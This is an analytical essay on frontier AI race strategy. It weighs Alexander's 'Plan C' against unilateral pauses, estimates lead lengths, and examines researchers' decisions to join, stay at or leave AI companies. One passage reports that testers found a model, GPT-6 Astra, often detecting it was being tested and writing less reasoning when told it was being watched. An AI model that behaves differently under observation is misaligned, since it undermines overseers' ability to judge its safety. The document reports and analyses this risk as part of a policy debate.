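1. The alignment-pilled companies race, and widen their lead over the others as much as possible.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI safe.
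4. They release it at the last possible moment before the other companies catch up.

This is the safer-competitor version of the argument, with the added condition that the careful companies must be far enough ahead to stop for a while and still release first. A careful company that stops years too early gives up its lead before it can use that lead on the models that matter most. In Zvi's summary of the case, a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, so much of humanity's chance of survival comes from Plan C, which SURA damages to improve the odds of Plan A.

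We can put this trade-off in a formula. Let a be the chance of a global pause, S(A) the chance that humanity survives if there is one, and S(C) the chance that it survives under Plan C. Then:

chance of survival = a × S(A) + (1 − a) × S(C)

Suppose, for illustration, that a campaign for stopping alone raises a from 10% to 15% but lowers S(C) by 2 percentage points, and that S(A) is 90%.

| S(C) before the campaign | Chance of survival without the campaign | Chance of survival with it | Change |
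|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 72% | 71.3% | −0.7 points |
| 50% | 54% | 54.3% | +0.3 points |
| 30% | 36% | 37.3% | +1.3 points |
| 10% | 18% | 20.3% | +2.3 points |

The same campaign does good if Plan C has poor prospects and harm otherwise. Alexander accepts something like this, since the assumptions he says would make SURA reasonable include that alignment is very unlikely to succeed. People who agree about how hard it is to get a global pause can therefore still disagree about SURA because they disagree about how well Plan C would go.

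### What his probabilities are conditional on

In an exchange with Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, Alexander put the overall chance of doom at 25% and said that "a really good Plan C+" has a more than 90% chance of working.

The second figure, 90%, applies only if the plan goes really well. Alexander said that this would be a much better world than he expects, so S(C) in the formula should be lower than 90% for Plan C as companies would actually carry it out. He reached the figure by starting with his 25% and reasoning that the risk in such a favourable world was probably a little less than half of that. He did not estimate how much alignment research the companies could finish in a given number of months, so the 90% is not independent evidence that the lead would be long enough.

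To decide whether to stop, a company would need to know the chance of doom if it stops and the chance if it continues. Neither figure provides these, and the 25% is an average over both possibilities and many others.

Habryka found it "extremely wild" to expect companies to solve alignment alone with a lead of 6 to 12 months. He also objected to a small group building superintelligence and betting everything on its own success. He thought a government should be willing to risk war if a foreign laboratory is working towards superintelligence. Alexander replied that this matters only in the small fraction of cases where the American government takes alignment very seriously and China doesn't.

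### Zvi's objection to the excuse

Zvi argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. Alexander had compared working at a frontier developer with paying to use its models, since paying customers also support the race a little. The comparison appalled Zvi. He called it the old argument that doing something evil is fine because someone else will do it otherwise, and he rejects that argument completely.

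He is right that a leading researcher, who might bring the next model forward by days, contributes far more than a subscriber, who pays the developer perhaps a few hundred dollars a year. But size can't be his whole objection, because the argument he rejects is about whether an act makes any difference, and a researcher the company could easily replace might make very little difference.

However, Zvi doesn't treat the prohibition as absolute. He says racing to superintelligence seems "rather deontologically evil", though he is not a deontologist (someone who holds that certain acts are wrong whatever their results). He allows that people might have to race anyway after weighing the harms and benefits, as long as they don't pretend it is innocent. His position is closer to Alexander's than his tone suggests, because both would let a good enough Plan C justify taking part, but Zvi demands much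 more evidence first.

He also grants what he considers Alexander's strongest point, that much of humanity's chance of survival lies in Plan C because a global pause probably won't happen. He agrees that the world should prepare for Plan C while working for Plan A, but not that every person or group must do both, since some can work only on a pause while others prepare the fallback. Plan C would be ruined if every careful company and employee followed SURA, but a little more SURA might help both plans. He doubts Alexander's claim that people in the rationalist and effective altruist communities already agree on SURA, and considers even its weaker forms a minority view.

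Zvi is reasoning about marginal effects, much as a developer does when it says that one more company adds little risk. The reasoning is sound if few people will ever follow SURA. It gets weaker as the campaign succeeds, because if the only company with a lead stopped, the effect on Plan C would not be marginal.

The two also disagree about alignment. According to Zvi, Alexander thinks that models inherit some human virtue by learning to imitate people, and that later training on tasks with checkable answers can corrupt it. Zvi calls this highly misleading, but he agrees with Alexander about how Plan C could succeed. Researchers would use a series of ordinary, imperfect safety methods until AI could take over the alignment research, and each generation of AI would then help keep the next one safe. Zvi thinks these methods might fail even if researchers apply them well, and that the laboratories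 would probably apply them badly. He also thinks that even an AI that does what its makers want could lead to disaster, because nobody has a good plan for what to do with it. He is very unsure how likely these failures are, and he respects people who put the chance of doom under Plan C above 90%.

### A limited pause that ends if nobody follows

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Geoffrey Irving argues that Alexander criticizes a weaker version of a unilateral pause, and notes that Alexander admits this deep in his post. Irving defends a pause that includes a plan for what happens if the race continues. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic would announce that it had stopped all frontier training, and perhaps smaller experiments aimed at making models more capable. It would move the staff who did this work to alignment research and to products based on existing models. If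 the pause didn't lead others to pause, the company would resume training.

The company also defines the pause for itself and can do so in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition that fits every developer. It says it would like to improve the definition with other companies and countries over time.

Irving's version requires much less confidence that rivals will follow than a permanent stop does. In the LessWrong estimate from the previous section, the chance of a good outcome is 80% if the careful company builds the technology first and 60% if a rival does. Suppose the company has a one-in-three chance of coming first, and that total risk falls by 10 points if rivals follow its lead. If it stops forever and nobody follows, it loses its chance of coming first, and the chance of a good outcome falls by a third of 20 points, or 6.7 points. If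 it pauses for two months, its chance of coming first might fall from 33% to 28%, which lowers the chance of a good outcome by 1 point.

| Kind of stop | Cost if nobody follows | Gain if others follow | Chance of being followed at which it breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 6.7 points | 10 points | 40% |
| Two months, then resume | 1 point | 10 points | 9% |

The comparison overstates the case for a short pause if rivals are less likely to respond to it. A competitor that knows the pause will end in two months can wait it out, and has more reason to if its payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma. The pause could work in a stag hunt, because a rival that prefers mutual restraint would get a chance to stop too and some evidence of good faith. Two months might still be too short for a rival's board to decide anything, and the company gives up more with a longer pause.

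Irving also disputes the claim, which he attributes to Alexander, that it is strictly easier to get companies to agree to a conditional pause than to a unilateral one. Logically, a company that would pause whatever others did should also be willing to pause if they do. But a company that makes a conditional promise has to decide later whether the condition has been met, using ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, and Irving says companies don't tend to act on that kind of evidence. A company that stops first doesn't have to judge its rivals' behavior, at least until it decides whether to resume.

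The 2026 pauses support him on this, since OpenAI and Anthropic stopped different kinds of work and each would have had to judge whether the other's pause counted. Anthropic announced its delay four weeks after Irving's post. The delay resembled his proposal in that the company chose its own definition of a pause and moved engineers to safety work, but it didn't invite rivals to follow.

Irving's argument does little to weaken Alexander's case against a permanent stop. A company that resumes after two months keeps most of its lead for Plan C. The remaining disagreement is whether a short pause is worth the smaller loss, which depends mainly on how rivals would respond.

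### "We are the good guys"

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has considered Alexander one of his heroes since he was a teenager. He says he has only medium confidence in his views about AI, but he thinks Plan C is the opposite of what he learned from Alexander's essays.

Alexander called logical debate an asymmetric weapon because it works better for people who are right, whereas violence is symmetric because it works equally well for either side. Vitalik connects this with an older moral rule that we should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. People on both sides of a conflict usually believe they are right, so someone who fights to win because he is sure of his cause may be defeating someone whose cause is equally good.

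He thinks Plan C fails this test. He compares it with the openly nationalist position of an American entrepreneur who wants the United States to dominate AI. He finds Alexander's tone far wiser, but says the two plans are functionally almost the same. Both rest on the argument that powerful AI is dangerous, that "we are the good guys", and that we should therefore build it before the bad guys do. He thinks the AI community around San Francisco has moved from seeking large coalitions to trusting small ones.

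Vitalik also says that to someone who doesn't expect superintelligence soon, Plan C looks like a few people in one country trying to control who gets a technology as important as the industrial revolution. This is one reason he sympathises with laboratories in China and elsewhere that publish their models' weights. American companies accuse some of these laboratories of "distillation attacks", meaning training their models on the answers of American ones. He finds it hard to take that label seriously.

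In his reply, which Pace quotes, Alexander said he favours bargains in which everyone gains and had often described a mutual pause as his first choice. He accepted that the careful companies might fail to agree on a pause among themselves.

The reply answers part of the charge. A nationalist who wants to dominate wouldn't stop if China did, and Alexander would want everyone to stop. But a rival can't see that difference until somebody offers it an agreement, because a company following Plan C otherwise behaves exactly like one that wants to win. The rival has the same reason to speed up in either case. The saviour premium in Tan's model works in the same way, since two companies that each believe they are the safer one will both hurry. A company that sincerely shares Alexander's order of preference would therefore have to make an early, public offer to pause, in a form a rival could accept,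 because the first step of Plan C makes such an offer harder to believe.

Vitalik's test also has a weakness. If every company that considered itself careful stopped, the world would be better only if the careless ones did not then decide the outcome. Someone proposing a rule for everyone can't assume that everyone will follow it. Glover raised this objection to asking what would happen if everyone did the same.

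### Backing the lesser evil

Alexander's reply also contained several analogies, which Pace describes as being about "supporting the lesser of two evil companies in a race to extinction". Pace had already argued, in the LessWrong exchange about murder and doomsday machines, that other people's wrongdoing doesn't excuse one's own. He writes that Alexander is brave to stand up to so many critics if he is right, and shows poor judgement if he is wrong, and that the strongest argument should win rather than the loudest. But he finds Alexander's position deeply distasteful and wants to replace the analogies with better ones.

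Backing the lesser of two evils is often reasonable. A voter who dislikes both candidates may choose the less dangerous one, because one of them will take office whatever he does and his vote only affects which. The analogy fits a race between AI companies if one of them will certainly build superintelligence whatever anyone does, and if supporting one company only affects which one does.

None of these conditions is certain to hold. A company's supporters also give it money, talent and respectability, which can make the whole race faster. Pace's title refers to joining the race, which is less like voting than supporting a company is. Someone who starts or works for a frontier developer is more like a person who runs for office on a platform he considers very dangerous because the other candidate's platform is worse. He might be right to run, but he can't claim to be merely choosing between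 two options other people gave him.

The possibility of stopping both companies matters most. Governments can restrict AI companies, whereas voters can't usually cancel an election. Alexander wants governments to do this, so he would say that his analogies apply only after that effort has failed. But it's hard to know when that has happened, because a campaign for a global pause can go on for years without succeeding or definitively failing. In the meantime, people who support the more careful company as the lesser evil are already helping it build AI.

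### How long the lead is

Plan C needs a lead of some length, and in November 2026 the public evidence for one was weak. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 by 12 November. A week later, Zvi reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra matched it on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and was only three points behind on the index of Artificial Analysis, another testing organisation. Equal scores don't guarantee equal usefulness, and after more experience with Astra, Zvi wrote in *AI #197* that it was intelligent but had become worse in many practical ways. The companies may also have better models that they haven't released. Still, if a competitor can catch up on one major index within about a week, it isn't obvious that the leader is 6 to 12 months ahead.

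The length depends on which companies count as careful. Suppose there are only five developers, and the first leads the second by one month, the third by three, the fourth by five and the best Chinese developer by nine. These gaps are invented, but they roughly fit Amodei's remarks that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and that China is at most 6 to 12 months behind.

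| Companies that pause together | Time before an outsider catches up |
|---|---|
| The leader alone | 1 month |
| The top two | 3 months |
| The top three | 5 months |
| All four American companies | 9 months |

If the leading company paused alone, it would have almost no time before competitors caught up. Habryka's figure of 6 to 12 months makes sense only for a pause that includes nearly every American developer, some of which Alexander might not call alignment-pilled. A pause that broad also requires trust between competitors, which the race that begins Plan C is likely to damage.

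A company could try to lengthen its lead first, but there may not be much time. After METR published its estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made an intelligence explosion in 2027 his baseline scenario, according to Zvi's *AI #194*, and Christiano warned of a material risk of AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Zvi thinks people have changed their forecasts too much, and that things may still look mostly normal in 2029. But if the dangerous point is a year away, a company that wants to turn a one-month lead into a six-month lead must make 17 months' worth of progress while its rivals make 12, so it would have to move about 40% faster than they do all year.

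Faster research also shortens any lead. If a rival is six months behind at its present speed and AI then doubles that speed, it will catch up in three months. Plan C can still work only if AI speeds up alignment research at least as much as it speeds up everything else. Zvi mentions a finding that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on safety research tasks, which is a discouraging early sign.

Zvi and Alexander both recognise that racing to gain a lead also shortens the time before dangerous models arrive. Suppose rivals would reach the dangerous point in 36 months if the careful company stopped. If it races instead, it gets there in 24 months, and its rivals, who learn from its work, get there in 30. The careful company then has six months with the dangerous model before its rivals catch up, but they arrive six months sooner than if it had stopped. Safety researchers also get only 24 months with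 weaker models instead of 36, so racing is worthwhile only if they learn more from six months with the dangerous model than they would have from those 12 extra months.

### Whether a company would use it for safety

A company with a lead would also have to give up the profit it could make from that lead. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) considers OpenAI's August pause expensive and admirable, but she also reports that testers of the first GPT-6 Astra found it could detect about half the time that it was being tested. When they told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote much less. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

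This is one decision by one company, and Alexander could say that Plan C depends on more careful companies. Anthropic's six-week delay supports him, because the company gave up time on its next model even though no incident forced it to. But six weeks in November is weak evidence about whether a company would hold back a superintelligent model for six months while customers and shareholders waited.

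In September Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, said that "you can't do safety from second place" (listed in Shapira, 2026, *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*). This view supports the first step of Plan C but makes the third harder. A company that holds it will try hard to stay ahead, but also has a reason to end its safety work early whenever a rival gets close. Heck's statement also conflicts with some early supporters' belief that Anthropic would stay slightly behind the leaders.

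An OpenAI employee who writes as roon has observed that organisations tend to end up speeding up the arrival of powerful AI, whatever their original goal. The writer Ruxandra Teslo told *The New York Times* that some people in the industry want an external force to stop them because they feel unable to stop themselves. Zvi quotes both in *Being Against Handoverism*. If they are right, people who now sincerely intend to pause at the critical point may find it harder to do so when they reach it.

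### Who decides when

Under Plan C, the careful companies must judge for themselves when AI is about to become dangerous and when a rival is about to catch up. A company that misjudges a rival's progress may release too late and lose the race, or release too early and give up time it could have spent on safety work. Suppose it expects a rival to catch up in six months, with a standard error of two months. To be 95% sure of releasing first, it must release about 3.3 months before the expected date, which leaves only 2.7 months for safety work.

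OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its basic models, a measure of how badly they predict text, has changed over time, and suggested that this could help the industry pace itself. If every developer reported perplexity to the same outside body, companies would have to guess less about each other's progress. But they would also learn how close their rivals were, and Armstrong and colleagues found that such knowledge can make a race more dangerous.

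Anthropic's safety policy already contains a partial version of Plan C, since it requires the company to delay a highly capable model while the company has a clear lead. With a gap as narrow as the one in November, that requirement would probably never apply.

There is also no agreed plan for what to do after succeeding. Critics use "handoverism" for the idea that people should let AI systems take charge. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, rejects it, and so does Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor AI. Barak admits that this would require limiting the rate of progress and that he doesn't know a good way to do so. Zvi considers every alternative he has found at least as bad as a handover, except not building superintelligence. If he is right, a company that completes all four steps of Plan C will still have to make a decision on everyone's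 behalf, with perhaps only weeks to consult anyone.

The table sets out where the main participants disagree.

| Question | Alexander | His critics |
|---|---|---|
| **Factual** | | |
| Does pressure to stop alone damage the fallback? | Yes, because it weakens the careful companies | Zvi: yes if everyone follows it, but a little more might help |
| How likely is the fallback to work? | Over 90% if companies carry it out really well | Habryka: a lead of 6 to 12 months is far too little to bet on; Zvi: very uncertain |
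| Is a conditional pause easier to get than a unilateral one? | Yes, on Irving's reading | Irving: not always, because companies rarely act on ambiguous evidence about rivals |
| Must a company that stops alone lose its lead? | Yes, if it stops with no plan for a continuing race | Irving: no, it can resume if nobody follows |
| **Moral** | | |
| Is racing wrong even if it may lower total risk? | No, if efforts to get a mutual pause have failed | Zvi: it seems evil, though people might still have to do it |
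| May people who trust their own intentions try to win? | Yes, as a fallback after bargaining | Vitalik: no, because their opponents trust theirs too |
| Is helping a careful developer like choosing a lesser evil? | Yes | Pace: those analogies are poor ones |

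## A researcher's choice to join, stay or leave

As Alexander defines it, stopping alone also means that employees who take alignment seriously should quit, even if they work on safety. An employee who stays can use the same excuse as her employer, that someone else would do the work anyway. Her excuse is stronger in one respect, because a popular employer usually has another candidate waiting, while a company can only guess what its rivals would do without it.

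### What one worker changes

The excuse relies on replaceability, the extent to which someone else would do a worker's job if she didn't. If she accepts a post, the next candidate works somewhere else. If she refuses, he takes the post and she works somewhere else. So:

effect of accepting = (her effect in the post − his effect in the post) + (his effect elsewhere − her effect elsewhere)

The table applies this to five invented cases. One unit is a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, or about 8,000 expected deaths. A minus sign means the work lowers the risk. Capabilities researchers make models more powerful.

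| Post | Her effect in it | His effect in it | His effect elsewhere | Her effect elsewhere | Net effect of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities researcher; he would leave AI | +10 | +8 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Capabilities researcher; he would fill an empty post at a rival | +10 | +8 | +8 | 0 | +10 |
| Safety researcher | −10 | −8 | −5 | −6 | −1 |
| Rare safety specialist | −10 | −1 | −1 | −6 | −4 |
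| Rare capabilities specialist; he would leave AI | +10 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +9 |

If a researcher takes the capabilities job and the next candidate leaves AI as a result, the excuse that he would have done the work anyway mostly holds, although the remaining 2 units still amount to 16,000 expected deaths. If he instead fills an empty post at a rival, the excuse fails completely, because she has added a whole researcher to the industry and the net effect is the full 10 units.

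Replaceability also reduces the credit a researcher can take for good work. The safety researcher lowers risk by 10 units in her job but by only 1 overall, because the next candidate is nearly as good and she gives up useful work elsewhere. Accepting the job could even raise total risk. If the company persuades the rejected safety candidate to take a capabilities job that would otherwise stay empty, and he adds 8 units of risk there, her acceptance raises the total by 12. This is plausible, since the careers charity 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting other roles to people who applied for safety work.

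A specialist with rare skills is hard to replace, so the argument that someone else would take the job hardly applies to her. A safety specialist can therefore take credit for most of the good she does in the job, minus the good she would have done elsewhere, while a capabilities specialist can hardly use that argument to excuse the harm her work does.

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) rejects the excuse that someone else would do a harmful job anyway. A company that offers someone a job probably expects her to do it better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the companies are short of talent, as in the second case in the table. 80,000 Hours adds that common sense gives people a strong reason not to do harmful work themselves, even if someone else would do it. Someone who judges acts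 only by their results won't accept that reason, but the point about scarce talent doesn't depend on it.

The charity quotes an anonymous adviser who argues the opposite. About 6,000 authors attended a leading AI conference in 2021, so the adviser reasons that one more person would add only a six-thousandth to capabilities research and might learn enough there to do valuable safety work later. The adviser is treating a researcher at a frontier developer as an average conference author, but the people who train the leading models are a much smaller and more influential group. The adviser concedes that the argument doesn't apply to big laboratories or funders.

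### Coxon's resignation and the colleagues who stayed

Jacob Coxon, a capabilities researcher who had worked on pretraining for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He said people at Anthropic believed they had to build the technology themselves because no one else would act responsibly. He called accepting the race a "hubristic gamble", according to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, and asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions.

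Coxon argued that people should be extraordinarily confident that no better approach is possible before they try to solve alignment in a hurry. He didn't claim that the race would end without him, but he thought a better approach was possible. He believed the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American developers more realistic, though preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving models.

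He had been at Anthropic for only four months. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left with no shares, because employees receive their first after six months, and so had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. That makes it hard to dismiss his warning as publicity for the share sale, although he still owned shares in OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. He also told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared it would have to cut corners later. He thought people there sometimes feared OpenAI and China too much, which helped them justify continuing. His accusation of irresponsibility was therefore about taking part in the race at all, and he offered no evidence of a particular lapse.

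Hubinger backed Coxon's warning but said that Anthropic was trying its best. Another colleague, Samuel Marks, leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems that may become too capable for people to check directly. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes him as saying that developers continue because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing against less responsible companies. Marks wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried, and that many staff desperately want to slow down. He said he stayed because he hoped his safety research would make extinction less likely.

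Marks and Hubinger could accept almost everything Coxon said about the danger and still have reason to stay, because they work on safety, whereas Coxon made models more powerful. If talent is scarce, his departure means the industry does less of that work, while theirs might mean it does less safety work. Their case for staying is weaker if safety research mainly helps the company sell models or look trustworthy while it races.

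Anthropic declined to comment to the BBC on its employees' posts, according to *Anthropic-chefen*, a Swedish report by Dagens PS. The report also quotes Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations. She was shocked by the posts but suspected that some of this was marketing before the companies sold shares.

Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The next day Senator Bernie Sanders said he agreed and would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. This is the most direct political response on record, but Sanders had already called for regulation. Amodei published his plan for pacing the frontier four days after Coxon's resignation. The timing suggests the resignation may have influenced him, but the reasons he gave were faster progress and the Hugging Face attack,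 and nearly 1,400 AI company employees had signed a letter in July calling for a slower pace. In *The Curve Bends You*, thezvi credits the attack, Coxon and other events together with alarming employees and getting Washington's attention, but nobody has separated their effects.

Coxon probably achieved far more by speaking publicly than by quitting. He told interviewers quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* that he had first decided only to leave, and a silent resignation after four months would have drawn little attention. He also needed support from a colleague who had stayed. Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’* reports that his thread gained attention after Hubinger, who was more senior, confirmed it.

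### A careful case for joining

Ten months earlier, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose views were close to Coxon's, had joined Anthropic. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, where he wrote about how AI might seize power. His new job was to help design Claude's constitution, the document that describes the character and behaviour Anthropic wants its model to have.

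In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, Going to Anthropic* (2025), Carlsmith put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more. He thought that Anthropic itself might well cause the disaster, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He also thought that AI's medical and economic benefits didn't currently justify building superintelligence, and that the only viable justification was that someone else might build it anyway. He openly relied on this relative-contribution argument, but he also supported global restraints that would remove its main premise by ensuring that nobody built superintelligence until it was much safer.

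He justified joining partly by arguing that Anthropic probably did more good than harm, because it could study frontier models, share evidence of danger and push for good regulation. He also felt worse when he imagined the industry without Anthropic, though he admitted that this comparison was tricky because its staff would be doing something else in that world. He was wary of relying on Anthropic to do the right thing when doing so would be very costly commercially.

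But Carlsmith didn't think his choice depended on whether the company did good overall. As a rough rule, an employee strengthens whatever her employer is doing, so someone at a harmful company should expect to do harm. A particular job can still be an exception, and he thought some people at companies worse than Anthropic were right to be there. In the table's terms, he was claiming to be a rare safety specialist.

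One objection to that claim is that a better constitution may not help much, because the worst danger probably comes from an AI that disobeys its instructions, and an instruction like "do not take over the world" is easy to write. Carlsmith gave this some weight but thought the work was worth trying. He also conceded that Anthropic already employed a worryingly large share of safety researchers, and that his joining made this worse.

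He answered the argument that developers should act as they would want every similar developer to act. Some competitors say they will charge ahead whatever anyone else does, so he didn't think their choices were linked to Anthropic's. This is a good reason to doubt that everyone would hold back if Anthropic did, but it doesn't apply to competitors who reason as Anthropic does.

Readers objected that Carlsmith's decision didn't fit well with his warnings. One thought the passages he had put in bold gave a very different impression from the rest. Another pointed out that many Anthropic employees seemed to share his views, yet the company's lobbying didn't appear to reflect them. If so, concerned employees may have less influence than they hope. Carlsmith said he might have pushed harder for regulation, but that he didn't know the details of what Anthropic was doing.

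### The advice from 80,000 Hours

In its review of working at frontier AI companies, last substantially updated in August 2024, 80,000 Hours concludes that "it's complicated". It recommends some jobs in safety research, information security and governance, even at a company that makes the world more dangerous overall. It advises against most other jobs, including capabilities research, sales, fundraising and human resources, unless people trust the company enough to want to help it succeed in general. Its rule of thumb is to avoid work whose main effect is to speed up the arrival of transformative AI.

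Some people object that nobody should help speed up AI development until there is a plan for making AI safe. Safety work can also speed it up, as training models on people's ratings did. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still lowers risk on balance, but admits that people disagree about which research does.

The exception 80,000 Hours makes for trusted companies is more troubling. Coxon said that his colleagues at Anthropic believed no one else would act responsibly, and people who believe that will easily conclude that their employer can be trusted. 80,000 Hours does warn applicants that companies select staff who believe in their decisions. It also discloses a possible bias. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which was co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, whose wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president.

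By autumn 2026 the charity's advice had become more urgent. On 22 October its podcast host, Rob Wiblin, told laboratory staff to check whether their current project was their best chance to delay recursive self-improvement or make it safer, and to move immediately if it wasn't, according to a summary in 80,000 Hours' *Archive* (2026). On 30 November, Rodriguez's *It's still up to us in 2027* urged everyone who could help to work on AI safety, because the next 12 to 18 months might include a point of no return. A short deadline strengthens the case for leaving a harmful job and weakens the case for taking one now to gain skills for later. It may also push people into the first safety job they can get, with less time to ask who else would have taken it.

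### The fact that would end the excuse

The physicist Joseph Rotblat began working on an atomic bomb in Britain because he feared that Germany would build one first, and he thought the Allies needed their own to deter Hitler from using it. In early 1944 he joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb. Late that year he learned that the Germans had abandoned their attempt. He asked to leave the laboratory at Los Alamos and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

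Rotblat's justification depended on the rival, Germany, and he could recognise when it no longer held. It didn't depend on how interesting he found the work or how much he liked his colleagues. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who left the project on grounds of conscience. The others tested the bomb in July 1945, after Germany had surrendered in May.

In a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Rotblat gave several reasons why his colleagues stayed. Many wanted to see whether the bomb would work before they debated its use. Some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought that most were content to let somebody else decide. The hope of ending the war with Japan was a serious reason, but it was a new one. A person who keeps replacing failed justifications can continue the work indefinitely without deciding that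 it is right.

Coxon, by contrast, rejected the argument while its factual premise still held. Nothing he said suggested that Anthropic's rivals had stopped. An AI worker who accepts the argument has a harder task than Rotblat, because her employer has several rivals and no single discovery would show that all of them had given up. She could still write down narrower conditions for leaving in advance and give them to a friend outside the company. For example, she might resign if her employer refused a verified pause that its main competitors had accepted, or if it released a model that its own testers couldn't judge safe. OpenAI released such a model, GPT-6 Astra, so anyone there who had set that condition would have had to resign.

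Carlsmith said he would have a strong reason to leave Anthropic if he couldn't do the public writing he wanted. The company agreed that he could write freely about AI, except that he needs approval to write about his work there. He was vaguer about the race. He thought Anthropic might one day have to drop out of it alone, but didn't say when, and he expected that if he left, it would most likely be for better work elsewhere.

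In an interview, Karnofsky, speaking for himself, said he would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, his decision would depend on whether stopping would persuade governments or rivals to act. That is sensible, but unclear signs are the most likely case, so the decision would probably rest on a political judgement made under pressure, when people at the company have the most to lose.

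### Shares, salaries and friends

A reader objected to Carlsmith's decision to accept shares in Anthropic, arguing that someone who assesses whether a model is safe shouldn't lose a fortune if the answer is no. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, but the sum was too large for him to turn down casually. He wanted some of the money for donations and some for his own security and family. He decided to accept the shares for now and keep thinking about it.

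An Anthropic employee replied that the value of his shares hardly affected his decisions, and that he had perhaps never thought about it when arguing for something commercially costly. Another reader pointed out that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee accepted that outsiders had no reason to take his word for it. He thought his friends, his status and the wish not to hurt people's feelings put more pressure on his judgement than his shares did.

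Giving the money away doesn't remove the conflict either. According to another commenter there, Anthropic matches relatively early employees' donations three to one, on up to half their shares. An employee with $4 million in shares who pledges half of them would direct $8 million to charity. If the match was also in shares and the share price halved, she would lose $1 million on the shares she kept and her charities would lose $4 million. A generous employee may therefore have more reason than a selfish one to want the company to succeed.

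Companies could instead pay safety staff entirely in cash, at the same total value. This would remove the direct conflict of interest, though an employee could still worry about losing her salary. If safety staff refused shares, they would take a large pay cut that capabilities researchers wouldn't, and Carlsmith worried that this would draw talented people away from safety. Someone with shares may also be more persuasive inside the company, because she can tell colleagues that the careful choice will cost her money too.

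Pay can also keep people quiet after they leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it or mention the agreements. 80,000 Hours advises employees to keep savings and friends outside the company, so that they can afford to resign and will hear from people whose income doesn't depend on the company's success.

### Who is left to object

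The best argument against resigning is that it removes the people most likely to object. Suppose 20 senior researchers at a company would oppose a reckless plan, and its leaders would drop the plan if at least 15 did. If six of the 20 have already resigned, only 14 are left to object, and the plan goes ahead. The replacements probably worry less, since they took the job after seeing why the others left.

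This argument gives worried employees a reason to stay only if they will object when it matters. Some Manhattan Project scientists who stayed did object. In July 1945 about 70 of them, mostly in Chicago, signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first making surrender terms public, but the petition never reached him.

Employees also have to know what their company is doing. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, reports that Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal law under which only the Commerce Secretary could ask a court to halt the training of a dangerous model. The secrecy made it hard for staff to object before the draft leaked. After heavy public criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that restricted state laws. In another case, OpenAI fired three safety researchers in simultaneous meetings. It seemed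 to Wiblin that the reasons they say they were given were pretexts, and OpenAI later alleged a more serious breach of trust without giving details. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but an employee who stays to object can do so only while the company employs her.

Wiblin thinks employees' objections work partly because companies fear losing talent. If so, employees who would never leave have less influence than those who might, and each public resignation makes the next threat more credible. A group can use this influence without anyone resigning. After OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023, most of the staff helped restore him as chief executive by threatening to leave for Microsoft. No frontier developer's staff are publicly known to have made a similar threat to stop a dangerous model.

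## Choosing a company to fund or buy from

Frontier developers get some of their money from donors, investors and customers who fear extinction from AI. These people may support the company they think is safest, but doing so lowers risk only if it changes something, such as which company is ahead, how fast the whole field moves, or what conduct companies expect people to pay for.

### What a point of advantage is worth

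In the LessWrong example, the chance of doom is 15% if the careful company comes first and 30% if a rival does. If funding or buying from the careful company raises its chance of being first by one percentage point and lowers that rival's chance by the same amount, total risk falls by 0.15 percentage points, or 12 million expected deaths. If it instead lowers the chance of an equally careful company, total risk doesn't change.

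Any speedup of the race reduces the benefit, as in the break-even formula for a careful entrant. In Tan's formula, if researchers learn at a rate of 0.5 a year and have two years left, each day lost to the speedup adds about 0.05 points to total risk. Three lost days would cancel the full 0.15-point benefit.

| Who loses the percentage point | No days lost | One day lost | Five days lost |
|---|---|---|---|
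| A rival with a 30% risk | −0.15 points | −0.10 points | +0.10 points |
| A rival with a 20% risk | −0.05 points | 0 | +0.20 points |
| A rival with a 15% risk | 0 | +0.05 points | +0.25 points |

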